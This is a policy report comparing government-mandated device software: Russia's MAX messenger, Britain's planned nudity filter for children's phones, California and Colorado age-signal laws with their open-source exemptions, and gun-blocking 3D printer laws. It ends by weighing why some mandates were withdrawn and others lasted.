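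People use the messenger their friends and relatives already use, so preinstalling another one does not make them switch. The Russian authorities responded by making the alternatives worse. In August 2025 the communications regulator restricted voice calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, saying that fraudsters and terrorists relied on them. Schools began moving class and parent chats to MAX. In February 2026 the authorities blocked WhatsApp and slowed Telegram, and the Kremlin's spokesman recommended MAX as the alternative. Many Russians got around the blocks with virtual private networks, which route traffic through another country, and some kept MAX on a spare phone, away from their contacts and photographs. They could protect themselves this way, but they had no realistic way to get the order repealed.

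### Company refusals and political opposition

It is unclear whether Apple's refusal defeated India's order. The refusal was never tested, because the government dropped the order about 85 days before the deadline. Apple also made only about 5% of India's smartphones, so the app could have reached nearly all the others without Apple. Samsung's reported refusal mattered more for coverage, because Samsung had about 15% of the market. Both companies had further leverage because India wants to become a global center of phone manufacturing.

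The Aadhaar case is better evidence of the industry's influence, because the ministry decided after consulting the companies and had issued no order that could cause an uproar in parliament. But the December backlash was still recent and may also have made officials cautious. Companies don't always win in India, either. In 2025 the government imposed strict testing on security cameras over fears of Chinese spying, despite industry lobbying.

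The claim that Apple rejects such mandates everywhere is also not entirely true, because in Russia it refused to preload the apps but agreed to advertise them during setup. On the day India's order became public, Tarun Pathak of the research firm Counterpoint predicted a similar compromise there, but the government withdrew the order before anyone could negotiate one. Apple stopped selling its products in Russia in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, so by the time Russia required MAX, the company had no business there to protect or threaten to close.

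Political competition could explain the different outcomes. India's opposition could challenge a minister in Parliament within a day of the first report, and newspapers published critical editorials. Russia's government faces no opposition that could do the same. But the countries also differ in their dependence on foreign manufacturers, the strength of their domestic technology companies, and the kind of app they chose. Two cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences.

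India's government also had less at stake than Russia's, because it could pursue most of its aims without putting an app on people's phones. Companies that resell used phones still have to check each one against the central IMEI database. When the ministry withdrew its order, it was testing a system through which those companies could send customer and device details directly to the state.

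## Britain's plan to block nude images on children's phones, 2025 to 2026

Britain's government wants Apple and Google to write their own software to block nude pictures on children's phones and tablets, whereas India and Russia told companies to install apps that the state had made or backed. The British software would not report anyone, a feature that drew much of the opposition to Apple's photo scanner and the European plans.

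### How a phone recognizes nudity

A nudity detector uses a classifier small enough to run on a phone. Developers train it on many pictures that people have labeled. When a picture arrives in a message, the app passes it to the classifier, which shrinks it to a small grid of pixels and scores how likely it is to show nudity. If the score is above a threshold, the app blurs or hides the picture. The phone can then discard the score.

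The same check can run when the camera is about to save a photo, when the user tries to send one, or when any app displays one. Checking everything on the display is the most demanding, because a screen that refreshes 60 times a second shows a new frame every 17 milliseconds. A filter would probably have to sample frames or check each picture as an app loads it.

Nudity is easier to detect than child abuse because the classifier does not have to determine a person's age or whether a picture is illegal, and developers can train and test it on lawful pictures of adults. A minister told the House of Lords that the technology blocks "all nudity, adult and child", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 4 Lord Nash contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026*. HarmBlock, the British product that the government cites as proof that blocking works, also stops the camera from taking a picture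 if it detects a child, so it must estimate age as well, and that estimate can be wrong too.

### What Apple and Google already offered

Apple's Communication Safety grew out of the message warnings that the company announced alongside its photo scanner in 2021. It warns children when they receive or try to send nude photos or videos in Messages, AirDrop, FaceTime and some other apps, according to Malwarebytes' *Children’s phones must block nude images by September, UK says* (2026). Apple first planned to alert the parents of younger children but dropped the plan before release. Now nobody is notified if a child chooses to view a blurred photo, according to iDrop News' *Apple Unveils New Child Safety Features in iOS 27*. MacStories noted that users could still see the content by clicking through a simple alert.

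Google's Sensitive Content Warnings blur nude images, but not videos, in Google Messages. The feature covers children whose parents supervise their accounts and unsupervised teenagers who are signed in. Adults can switch it on.

The warnings rely on SafetyCore, an Android component that classifies content for apps. Google began adding it to phones in late 2024 through a background update. Many owners discovered it only in early 2025 and complained that Google had installed a content scanner without asking them. Google replied that SafetyCore worked on the device and classified content only when an app requested it through a feature the user could control. The developers of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, agreed that it did not report content to anyone, but regretted that Google had not published the code or the models.

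Owners who found SafetyCore could uninstall it. The complaints were mainly about consent, since the component didn't send users' pictures anywhere. A filter that sends no reports can still cause a backlash if it is installed without notice.

Apple went further in Britain on March 24, 2026, when it released iOS 26.4 and began asking every user there to confirm that they are over 18 before using certain features. According to the forum post *Apple Forces UK iPhone Age Checks in iOS 26.4*, Apple first checks whether the account has a credit card or is old enough to belong to an adult. Anyone who does not pass can add a card, scan an official photo ID, or accept a teenager's restrictions, which include Communication Safety and a web filter.

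### From encouragement to a planned law

The government first sought voluntary action. Brodkin (2025), in *UK to “encourage” Apple and Google to put nudity-blocking systems on phones*, cited a December 15 Financial Times report that ministers wanted phones and computers to block explicit images by default, with no legal requirement "for now". Three days later, in its strategy on violence against women and girls, the government promised to make it impossible for children in Britain to take, share or view a nude image. In February 2026 the Home Office minister David Hanson said the government would consider "other means" if voluntary action fell short, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2026).

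Some members of the House of Lords wanted a law at once. On March 2 they debated an amendment that would have given ministers 12 months to require "tamper-proof system software" on every relevant device supplied in Britain. The software would have had to be "highly effective" at preventing people from recording, sending or viewing CSAM, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). When Lord Nash, a Conservative, pressed for such a measure, a minister replied that the government needed to better understand how accurate the tools were, and cited risks to privacy and data security.

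On June 8 Prime Minister Keir Starmer gave the companies three months to act. The online safety minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Commons that day that "we have the technology to act on this", according to Westminster Brief's *Digital Safety* (2026). The protections were to cover the camera, messaging apps, search and file sharing. The government's announcement included no test results that settled the earlier doubts about accuracy.

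The Liberal Democrats complained that Starmer was "begging" companies when he could legislate, and the Conservatives accused him of acting late, whereas opposition parties in India had attacked a mandate there as state snooping. British ministers therefore had little to gain in Parliament by backing down.

Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, reported the result on September 8. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, she said Apple and Google had made "significant commitments". Both had developed operating system changes that would make it harder for children to share nude images, and there had been progress toward blocking such images on children's devices instead of blurring them. Nandy said this did not meet the scale of the crisis, and promised a law requiring major technology platforms to build protections into devices. She also promised that apps used by children would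 have to stop them from accessing or sharing nudity.

The UK government set out three principles the next day. Phones must block nude images in every feature, including the camera and other companies' apps. Filters must be on by default, so that parents do not have to do anything. Only adults who pass a robust age check must be able to bypass them. By then Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister, and he kept the policy.

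Apple said it had shared plans with officials to strengthen Communication Safety. Google said it was pleased with the progress and stressed privacy and access to information, according to The Next Web's *UK will legislate to make Apple and Google block nude images*. Nandy said she would reconsider the need for a law if companies put solutions in place while officials were drafting it. She gave no timetable, according to *UK law for device-level child protections now in the works* (Figueiredo, 2026). On September 14, six days after Nandy's statement, Apple released the child safety features it had announced in June.

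### The case for blocking a picture before it exists

The IWF supports the British plan because a block in the camera could prevent new abuse images, whereas hash matching finds only known ones. Its hotline staff see images of children whom strangers have groomed or blackmailed into filming themselves. Child protection workers call this material "self-generated", although many dislike the term because it seems to blame the child.

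Nandy told Parliament that 91% of "these images" were self-generated. Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), the official record, marks a correction to that passage. In the government's June announcement, 91% was instead the share of 2024 abuse reports that contained some self-generated content.

According to IWF's *On-device nudity detection has ‘powerful role to play’* (2026), analysts confirmed abuse material in 311,610 reports in 2025. Of these, 266,397 (85%) contained at least one self-generated image or video, but such material made up only 25% of the individual images and 45% of the videos.

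The lower figures are still 111,610 images and 28,666 videos. There were almost twice as many reports as separate files, which suggests the same files turn up in many places. If so, preventing one picture could prevent many later reports. But the IWF finds material worldwide, and a British law would affect only devices in Britain, so the IWF's totals cannot show how many pictures the plan would prevent.

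British children can ask the IWF's Report Remove service to help take down sexual images of themselves. It received 19 reports involving sexual extortion in 2022, 394 in 2025, and more in six months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Some of the rise may come from more children knowing about the service, but a working block might still have stopped many of the nude pictures used against these children.

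Blocking also suits children who are afraid of getting into trouble. Barnardo's, a children's charity, asked the government to ensure that any system supports children who share images and does not shame or criminalize them. A phone that blocks a picture without reporting it creates no evidence against the child, but it also doesn't alert an adult if someone is pressuring the child. Levy and Robinson's proposed grooming warning would have let the child choose to alert a moderator, and Britain's plan could include the same option.

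### Mistakes in both directions

None of the government's announcements in June and September gave an error rate for HarmBlock or for Apple's and Google's tools. The dating app Bumble claimed 98% accuracy in 2019 for a detector that blurs unwanted nude pictures, but that single figure does not separate missed nudity from harmless pictures wrongly blocked. The false positive rates that German prosecutors measured were for recognizing illegal images, which is harder than detecting nudity.

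Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The table illustrates this with invented error rates. In this example, a child's phone displays 1,000 harmless pictures a day and a blackmailer demands ten nude ones.

| Nude pictures missed | Harmless pictures wrongly blocked | Wrong blocks per day | Chance that at least one of the ten gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 20 | 10% |
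| 5% | 0.5% | 5 | 40% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1 | 65% |

The last column assumes that each attempt is independent, but a blackmailer who found a pose or lighting that fooled the classifier could tell the next child to use it. No classifier can make nude pictures "impossible", so a law requiring that would either be unenforceable or push companies toward filters that block a lot of harmless material. The Lords' phrase "highly effective" is more realistic, but someone would still have to decide how many errors of each kind it allows.

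A wrong block does much less harm than a scanner's false alarm, because no stranger looks at the picture and nobody calls the police, but it still matters to the user. Companies have told ministers that people would not want phones to block holiday photos or a picture meant for a doctor. A classifier that measures nudity cannot recognize that a picture shows a famous sculpture, or that a 17-year-old is photographing a rash for medical advice.

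Apple's blur handles wrongly flagged pictures fairly well because the child can click past it. The government wants to remove that choice because a frightened child could also click past it. A block that the child can't dismiss therefore needs a more accurate classifier than a warning does, or a quick way for a parent or doctor to lift it for one picture. Under the three principles, the only way to lift the block is for an adult to pass an age check.

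### Proof of age

Adults give up some of their privacy for the filter. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, warned that mandatory identity checks would mean "the death of anonymity and internet privacy". *UK's Latest Online Safety Proposal Would Further Erode Privacy and Free Speech* (2026), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, adds that people who lose their anonymity also lose some of their freedom to speak.

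The size of that loss depends on how the check works. Apple already knows how long an account has existed and whether it has a credit card, so many adults pass without giving Apple anything new. The check mainly burdens people who have neither an old account nor a card and may not have a photo ID. If they cannot or will not prove their age, their phones stay filtered like a child's. A check that Apple or Google makes once, without telling apps or the government who passed, would also reveal much less than separate identity checks on every website. But the two companies would hold the proof, and anyone who wanted an unfiltered phone would need their approval.

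Malwarebytes questions whether companies can meet the government's demand that they collect no data. If executives risk prosecution, they will want records of what the software did and when. The risk that companies will keep such records is real, but a bill could reduce it by judging them on laboratory tests of the filter, which would not need logs from anyone's phone.

### Other apps and older devices

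In June, Apple's and Google's tools did not cover most of the phone, including the camera, search and many messaging apps. Apple (2026) lets other developers use its detector through a tool called SensitiveContentAnalysis, but each developer has to build it in. Richard Pursey, the founder of SafeToNet, which makes HarmBlock, criticized this approach in TechRadar's *Apple's new child safety features don't get to where the harm is*. He has a commercial interest in making this criticism, since HarmBlock works at the operating system level, but abusers can move a conversation to an app without Apple's tool.

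An operating system that checks everything avoids that problem, but in end-to-end encrypted apps its checks amount to client-side scanning, even if the phone only blocks what it finds.

Older devices leave another gap. A Conservative spokesperson told the Commons that 90% of 12-year-olds have hand-me-down phones. Ministers want the rules to cover phones already in use. According to Westminster Brief's transcript of the June 9 debate, a minister told the Lords that parents would only have to reset a phone before passing it on. If a parent forgets, the child gets a phone that still counts as an adult's. Some devices cannot get the software at all. A 2017 iPad Pro, for example, cannot run iOS 27, the version with Apple's newest controls.

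Children can also borrow an adult's phone or use a laptop. The December plan included computers, while the June announcement covered smartphones and tablets. In September the government had not decided which devices the law would cover. Levy and Robinson argued that a child has no reason to disable a tool that warns of grooming. A child has more reason to get around a nudity block, because a blackmailer can order the child to use another device and a teenager may want to send the picture. A filter on the victim's phone also cannot stop criminals from using AI to make fake nude images from ordinary photos.

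The filter is still useful despite these gaps, although they weaken the promise that nude pictures will be impossible. Many abusers probably approach children opportunistically, and a child who has to find another device has time to think or ask for help.

### What a later government could change

Signal called the promise of on-device scanning "cold comfort", arguing that a government that requires phones to scan for nudity could later require them to scan for political speech. In the Lords, the director of the Free Speech Union, a campaign group, asked how ministers would prevent this. The minister replied that the plan was about keeping children safe and that adults could switch the filter off. This addressed adults' privacy under the current plan, but the minister did not say what would stop a later government from changing the rules.

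Apple's Communication Safety shows how easily such a filter can be extended. In iOS 27, it also checks for gore and violence. Apple made that change voluntarily and for a reason many parents will welcome, but it needed only an ordinary software update. A government could demand that another category be added the same way, and the filter could censor political pictures just by blocking them, without reporting anyone, as Green Dam did.

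Britain's design has protections that Apple's photo scanner lacked. It needs no secret list of images, and researchers can test it with lawful pictures to see what it blocks. If it began blocking a new category that covered many pictures, users would soon notice, whereas a scanner that reports silently could search for something new without anyone noticing. Testing is less likely to reveal a narrow target hidden in the model, and HarmBlock's source code is not public.

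The adult's right to switch the filter off is the stronger safeguard. While it lasts, a government cannot use the filter to censor adults who have proved their age. It does not protect children or adults who refuse the age check. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, called client-side scanning "the least evil approach" but warned that it creates an infrastructure for scanning messages. A later government would have to connect that infrastructure to an authority and remove the adult's off switch to turn it into a reporting system. Both changes would require new rules, but the hardest part to build, a classifier that works across the whole phone, would already be in place.

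## Age signals, 3D printers and the exemption for open-source software, 2025 to 2026

Britain can ask Apple and Google for a nudity filter because those two companies control the operating systems on nearly all smartphones. No company has that control over open-source software, whose developers publish the code under a license that lets anyone copy, alter and share it. Linux, the best-known open-source operating system, comes in hundreds of versions called distributions, some produced by companies and many by volunteers. If a law made one distribution add a feature that its users disliked, someone could publish a copy without it.

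In 2026, US states twice faced the question of whether to exempt open-source software. California and Colorado wanted operating systems to report users' ages to apps, and both exempted open-source systems. New York and California wanted 3D printers to block the printing of guns, and an exemption would do much more damage there.

### California's age signal

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043) in October 2025. From January 1, 2027, operating systems must ask for a user's age at setup and send apps an age signal, but companies have until July 1 to add the question to devices set up earlier.

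App developers must request the signal when someone downloads and opens an app. The law then treats them as knowing the user's age range, even if they ignore the signal. If a developer has clear and convincing information that the signal is wrong, it must rely on that information instead. Some child-protection rules apply only to companies that know a user is a child, so a company that never asks about age can more easily claim not to know. California's privacy law, for example, bars a business from selling the personal data of someone it knows to be under 16 without permission, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Age verification signals* (2025) explains.

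Supporters call the age signal more private than having each website check ages. *Age verification signals* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, compares the methods. Typing in a birth date is easy for users but doesn't verify their age. Identity checks are more reliable, but people may have to send documents to dozens of sites, and many teenagers have none. Software that estimates age from faces or behavior needs a lot of personal data and is least accurate near the age limits. With the signal, a parent enters a child's age once, and apps receive only the age bracket. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that, unlike similar laws in other states, the law does not make users upload sensitive information.

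The signal offers this privacy because it requires no proof of age. A child who sets up a device alone can enter a false age as easily as on a website, so the system works best when a parent sets up the device and answers honestly.

Google and Meta backed the bill. According to *Google, Meta Among Tech Leaders and Child Advocates Voicing Support* (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, 2025), Meta said it favored centralizing age verification in app stores and operating systems. That would suit Meta, since Apple, Google and Microsoft would have to ask users their age. Legislators had also made the bill easier to accept. They reduced the six age brackets in a May 2025 version to four and dropped its requirement for parental consent before anyone under 16 could download an app.

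The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) opposed the law, arguing that the threat of penalties would push companies to demand identity documents even though the law does not. The law partly addresses this concern by protecting companies that make a good-faith effort to comply from liability for a wrong age signal. A cautious company might still want proof of age, but the law gives it little reason to ask for it.

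EFF also considers the law unconstitutional because it makes people state an age before they can reach lawful speech. In 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify ages. That decision gives California only limited support, because the Texas law concerned sexually explicit material, while California's signal also applies to dictionary and map apps.

### Why Linux developers objected

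AB 1043 defined an operating system provider as anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" the software. For Windows that is Microsoft, but for a Linux distribution it might be a few volunteers. In *A.B. 1856* (2026), a May 11 letter to legislators, EFF explained that many such projects have little revenue and no lawyers. Most open-source systems have no central accounts, and people download them without logging in. Some projects avoid collecting personal information on principle.

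MidnightBSD, a small volunteer project, decided it could not risk the law's penalties. It changed its license to bar Californians from using the system on desktop computers from 2027, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Some Linux Distros Skirt Age Verification Laws*. After volunteers on a mailing list discussed possible designs for an age signal, Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu distribution, described the discussion as informal in *Ubuntu's response to California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043)* and said it had "no concrete plans" to change Ubuntu.

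Carl Richell, who runs the Linux computer maker System76, doubted that the signal would work, because a child could reinstall the operating system or create a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside the real one) and claim to be an adult there. He also expected app developers to protect themselves by treating any device that sent no signal as belonging to a child under 13. Adults on Linux would then get a restricted internet unless their distribution joined the scheme.

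A stricter proposal in New York showed how poorly the idea of a provider can fit open-source software. Senate Bill S8102A would have required device manufacturers to verify users' ages and would not have accepted a user's own statement. Richell pointed out that its wording could make a person who downloaded Linux the "device manufacturer" of their own computer.

The developers negotiated their exemption, first in Colorado, where a similar bill was under debate. In March 2026, Richell met Senator Matt Ball, a co-author of the bill, who suggested excluding open-source software. Soller (2026) reported this the same day in *On the unfortunate need for an "age verification" API*. Staff at System76 and Red Hat, another Linux company, then helped check the draft wording for gaps. According to System76's *Colorado and California Exempt Open Source from Age Attestation*, they hoped that a precedent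 in Colorado would influence California, and shared their wording with people lobbying there.

### What the exemption covers

California already had a suitable bill, AB 1856. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who wrote AB 1043, had introduced it in February 2026 after Newsom asked legislators to address complaints from streaming services and game developers. Families often share one streaming account across several devices, so a device's signal may not match the person watching. By April the bill also covered browsers and websites.

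Linuxiac's *California Bill Adds Open-Source Carve-Out to Age Verification Rules* (2026) dates the open-source exemption to an amendment published on May 18. The Assembly passed the bill 68 to 1 ten days later. EFF welcomed the exemption but kept opposing the extension to browsers and websites until senators removed it in July. EFF then withdrew its opposition in Alajaji's letter *A.B. 1856* (2026), but still objected to the underlying law. The Senate passed the final version 39 to 0 on August 26, the Assembly agreed 69 to 0 the next day, and Newsom signed it on September 10.

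The signed text, which GovBuddy and CalMatters reproduce, keeps the broad definition of an operating system provider but excludes anyone who distributes either an operating system or an application under a license that lets users copy the software, change it and pass it on.

All the common open-source licenses meet this test, so the law doesn't cover Debian, Fedora, Ubuntu and similar distributions, according to Tom's Hardware's *California lawmakers unanimously pass Linux exemption from age-verification law*. It still covers Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. According to CyberInsider (2026), SteamOS, Valve's gaming operating system, is a harder case because Valve distributes its Linux base together with closed software.

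The exception applies only to operating system providers. App stores and app developers have separate duties, and using an open-source license does not exempt them. A volunteer developer with an open-source app in Apple's store must therefore still request the signal. The law does exclude components that consumers never download as stand-alone apps, such as the shared libraries that Linux systems install in the background.

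The wording could also exempt too many companies, because it excludes distributors rather than products, and distributing one open-source "application" seems to be enough. Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) argues that Microsoft and Google could try to claim the exemption for that reason. A court would probably reject the claim, since accepting it would exempt the companies that legislators set out to regulate. EFF had asked in May for clearer drafting and for an answer on commercial products built from open-source systems, but the wording did not change.

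Colorado drafted its exemption more carefully. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Age Attestation for Users of Computing Devices* was approved on June 3, 2026, and applies from July 2028. It exempts developers as well as operating system providers, but only if they place no technical or contractual limits on installing altered versions of their software. This condition denies the exemption to a phone maker that publishes its code but locks its phones to run only the maker's own copy. The table compares how the two laws would probably treat some common cases.

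| Case | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Linux distribution that users can freely alter and install | Exempt | Exempt |
| Phone with an open-source system that rejects altered versions | Arguably exempt | Covered |
| Open-source app in a commercial app store | Must request the signal | Exempt if users can install altered versions |
| Closed system from a company that also publishes open-source apps | Probably covered | Probably covered |

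Colorado's condition fits the reason for an exemption. A mandate on a software distributor achieves little when users can replace the software, but a maker that can stop them from replacing it has the same control as Apple and can carry the same duty.

### Printers that refuse to make guns

A 3D printer builds an object in thin layers, usually from melted plastic. A program called a slicer converts a file describing the object's shape into thousands of movements, and the printer's built-in software, called firmware, carries them out. People can use these printers to make gun parts at home without a serial number that police could trace. Everytown, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, says California police have recently found printed guns and parts in investigations involving convicted felons.

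New York was the first state to require 3D printers to block gun designs, according to Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the requirement on May 27, 2026, as part of the state budget. It was due to take effect that summer, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*.

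California followed with AB 2047, which became law on September 26, 2026. The state's Department of Justice must publish performance standards for software that detects gun designs and for the controls that stop a printer from printing them. A manufacturer must attest that a printer has the blocking technology before the department adds the printer to a public list, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Firearms* (2026). From 2029, nobody may sell or transfer a printer without the technology, and it will be a crime to disable the technology knowingly and with a prohibited intent, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026).

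Washington legislators proposed a similar bill, HB 2321, before New York acted. According to News From The States, Washington was one of six states that tightened their rules on printed or untraceable guns in 2026. Those rules include limits on making guns and sharing design files, as well as requirements for printers. A Minnesota proposal on printed guns failed to advance.

The software could run in the slicer, in the firmware or on a company's server. It could compare each design with a library of known gun files, much as a perceptual hash finds copies of known pictures, or use a classifier trained to recognize the shapes of gun parts. Matching would miss redesigned parts. A classifier might recognize them but would also make mistakes, because a barrel is a kind of tube and many small gun parts resemble ordinary levers and brackets. People can also print a part in several pieces and join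 them later. Detection would be hardest in firmware, which receives a list of movements and would have to reconstruct the shape from them.

Opponents say nobody can build such a detector. NRA-ILA's *California* (2026), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, attributes this view to 3D-printing professionals. EFF's *We Can Still Stop California’s 3D Printer Surveillance Scheme* (2026) also calls the mandate impossible to implement. This overstates the case, since software can easily recognize an exact copy of a known file. But opponents are right to doubt that it can reliably recognize altered parts, and people determined to make guns would soon learn to alter them.

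False alarms would mostly affect people with no interest in guns. If one design in 100,000 is a gun part and the detector wrongly refuses one harmless design in 1,000, about 99% of its refusals would be mistakes. A wrongly refused print is less serious than a false accusation of child abuse, but it could still stop a small business from making its product.

Running the check on a server would provide more computing power and an up-to-date library, but it would let the manufacturer see what its customers print. In *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder*, EFF warned that New York's law would let manufacturers collect users' data and lock them into their products. A company required to stop people from bypassing its gun detector also has a legal excuse to block rival firmware and slicers.

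Hobbyists worry most about that last point, because many run open-source firmware they can modify. When California's bill first appeared, 3DTested's *California bill would restrict 3D printer sales to state-approved models* predicted that the bill would probably outlaw modified firmware. The final law should be narrower, since changing firmware to improve print quality is not in itself a crime. But a manufacturer may find it hard to attest that a printer blocks gun printing if its owner can replace the blocking software.

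These objections lost the bill some votes but did not stop it. The Assembly gave its final approval on August 31 by 60 votes to 18, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026), four days after passing the age-signal amendments with no votes against. The final bill did allow more time than the version the Assembly passed in May, which would have required a detection algorithm in every model by July 2028, as Jones (2026) reported in *California passes bill declaring death-by-algorithm to 3D-printed ghost guns*.

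### Who could switch to exempt software

California's age-signal law has not taken effect, so nobody can yet count the children who avoid the signal by switching to Linux. The closest evidence concerns age checks on websites, which people can avoid with a virtual private network (VPN). The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites a French regulator's report that 23% of minors in Britain said they could bypass blocking measures. It also cites a claim by Top10VPN, a company in the VPN business, that demand for VPNs rose by 275% on the day Pornhub cut off access in Texas.

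Neither figure predicts how many children would change operating systems. The Texas surge included adults, and the company did not say how many people were behind the increase. Setting up a virtual private network takes minutes, but installing Linux can mean erasing the computer and giving up some familiar games and apps. Changing systems is even harder on phones, which many children use more than computers, because iPhones run only Apple's system and the open-source alternatives to Google's Android work on a limited number of models.

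The exemption for Linux is a small gap, because most children who want to avoid the signal will have easier options. They can give a false age when they set up a device, or persuade a parent to do it. They can also open a website in a browser, since legislators dropped the duties on browsers and websites. The law closes part of that gap by treating a developer that has received a signal as knowing the user's age on its website too, but a site without an app never has to request a signal.

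How much a child gains by switching to Linux will depend on what apps do when they receive no age signal, which the law does not specify. If developers treat these users as young children, as Richell predicted, switching would not help children and would inconvenience adults. But developers have a commercial reason to treat them as adults, which would let children avoid the law by using Linux, because restricting every Linux user would drive some customers away.

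Richell also defends the exemption on principle, arguing that open-source systems do not profile children or show them targeted advertising, so collecting ages on them would reduce privacy without making anyone safer. This describes the operating systems fairly, but the age signal is meant mainly for apps, and a child can use commercial chat and game apps on Linux that do collect data. The practical defense is better, because California could fine volunteers or drive them out of the state but could not stop people from downloading their software.

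The same exemption would make a printer law ineffective. An age-signal law is meant to protect millions of children, and if one child installs Linux to avoid the signal, the others keep whatever protection the law gives. But a printer law is aimed at the few people who want to make illegal guns, and they have the strongest reason to find firmware without a detector. They already need some technical skill to assemble a working gun, so having to replace firmware may not deter them. They could also keep an old printer, buy one in another state or build one from parts.

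Without an exemption, California's printer law will still stop some people, particularly those who download a well-known gun file and expect an ordinary printer to make the gun. New York also restricts access to design files, an approach similar to California's duty on websites that host AI models. This approach avoids regulating every copy of a printer's firmware, but it raises a free speech question because a court might treat a design file as protected expression and not as a gun part. Before passing the law, New York's legislators reduced the risk to people who share files lawfully.

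## Why some mandates were withdrawn and others lasted

California's printer law passed although opponents warned that gun-detection software would make mistakes and could collect users' data. Elsewhere, similar complaints preceded a rollback. Six explanations recur in these disputes: people feared surveillance, they could not turn the software off, the government acted secretly or hastily, device makers refused to cooperate, researchers published evidence of a technical failure, or the mandate lacked a firm legal basis.

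The table compares the cases on the points that are easiest to check. It includes Apple's photo scanner, which no law required. A dash means the question does not apply or the evidence is unclear.

| Case | Can the user turn it off? | Does it report to others? | Did makers cooperate? | Serious flaw published? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Dam, China | Yes, with a password | No evidence that it did | Some did | Yes | Rollback for home computers, not schools |
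| Anti-theft lock, California | Yes | No | Yes, after opposing it | No | Lasted |
| Child-monitoring apps, South Korea | Not lawfully | Yes, to parents and the operator | Yes | Yes | One app went, the duty stayed |
| National certificate, Kazakhstan | Only by losing access to sites | Yes | No, browser makers blocked it | Exposure was the purpose | Three failed attempts |
| Apple's photo scanner | Yes, by leaving iCloud Photos | Yes, above a threshold | Apple designed it | Yes | Apple canceled it |
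| Detection orders, EU | No | Yes | Some companies objected | Yes, in similar tools | Governments chose voluntary scanning; talks continue |
| Section 121, Britain | No | Depends on the tool | No | – | Power remains; no orders by March 2025 |
| Aarogya Setu, India | Not for workers at first | Employers could check a worker's status | Not involved | – | Softened in about two weeks |
| Sanchar Saathi, India | Unclear | Yes, when a user reports something | No | No | Rollback in five days |
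| Required apps, Russia | In part | MAX lacks end-to-end encryption | Apple did in part | – | Lasted and grew |
| Nudity filter, Britain | Adults only, after an age check | No | In part | – | Government is preparing a law |
| Age signal, California | No, but parents can enter any age | Yes, an age bracket to apps | Google did; Linux developers objected | – | Narrowed; starts in 2027 |
| Gun-blocking printers, New York and California | No | Depends on the design | – | – | Both states passed laws |

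### How well the explanations fit

Surveillance fears seem to produce protest more reliably than they end mandates. They may explain why India withdrew the Sanchar Saathi order, Apple abandoned its scanner and EU governments dropped compulsory scanning. But South Korea kept its mandate after the Smart Sheriff audits, and Russia has kept MAX compulsory.

The lack of an off switch is a weaker explanation. California's anti-theft lock law lasted, and owners could disable the lock, but Green Dam and Apple's scanner both failed even though users could uninstall the first and avoid the second. An off switch does little to reassure critics who expect most people to keep the default setting, as the OpenNet Initiative expected with Green Dam.

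China's ministry published the Green Dam order three weeks before the deadline, and India's telecom department sent the Sanchar Saathi order to phone makers privately. Survey evidence suggests that secrecy makes people angrier. *User Attitudes Toward the Inspection of Encrypted Traffic* (Ruoti, O'Neill and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 1,976 people about the kind of interception that Kazakhstan's certificate made possible. Most saw legitimate uses for it, but they strongly supported notice and consent, and many said they would react badly if they discovered it was being used without their knowledge. However, openness did not save other plans. Apple published its design in detail, and the EU has debated scanning for more than four years. Russia's order to preinstall MAX lasted even though companies had only weeks to comply.

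Companies' refusal to comply mattered most in Kazakhstan, because browser makers could disable the certificate themselves. In India, their refusal coincided with an uproar in Parliament, so nobody can isolate its effect. Acer and Lenovo had already complied with the Green Dam order when China's ministry backed down. In Britain, Apple and Google partly cooperated, which led ministers to promise a law.

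Published flaws hurt Green Dam and Apple's scanner but did not end South Korea's mandate. India withdrew its order even though no serious flaw had become public.

Opponents in India and the EU raised doubts about legality, but no court ruling settled either dispute. Kazakhstan's first attempt came closest to a legal defeat, failing after organizations took legal action. How a mandate is issued seems to matter more than how strong its legal basis is. Ministries in China and India could withdraw or soften their orders without a vote, and did so within weeks. California's legislators narrowed the age-signal law but kept it. MAX, which Russia also imposed by government order, is an exception to this pattern.

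### Mandates that few people noticed

These cases are a biased sample because most of them became known through a public dispute. Suppose governments issue 100 mandates, 20 cause a dispute, and governments withdraw ten of those 20 and no others. Someone who studies only the disputed mandates will conclude that governments withdraw half of all mandates, when the true rate is one in ten.

Three other requirements have caused less controversy. Since 2012, American mobile carriers have sent wireless emergency alerts about storms, missing children and other dangers. Carriers choose whether to join, but those that do must follow federal rules. A cell tower broadcasts the same message to every compatible phone in range, so it needs no list of phone numbers and the phones send nothing back. Newer phones can compare their location with the danger zone and hide alerts that do not apply. Users can switch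 off most alerts, but not national ones.

The EU has required eCall in new models of cars and light vans since March 2018. When sensors detect a serious crash, the car calls the emergency number 112 and sends its location, direction of travel and identification number. Drivers cannot normally turn the system off. To prevent tracking, the EU's 2015 eCall regulation forbids constant monitoring and lets the system keep only the car's last few positions. The system connects to the mobile network only in an emergency.

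India's panic button mandate came from the same telecom department as the Sanchar Saathi order. Rules issued in 2016 required phones sold from 2017 to place an emergency call when the user held down a number key or pressed the power button three times. From 2018, phones also had to include satellite positioning. The button limits tracking because it does nothing until the user presses it.

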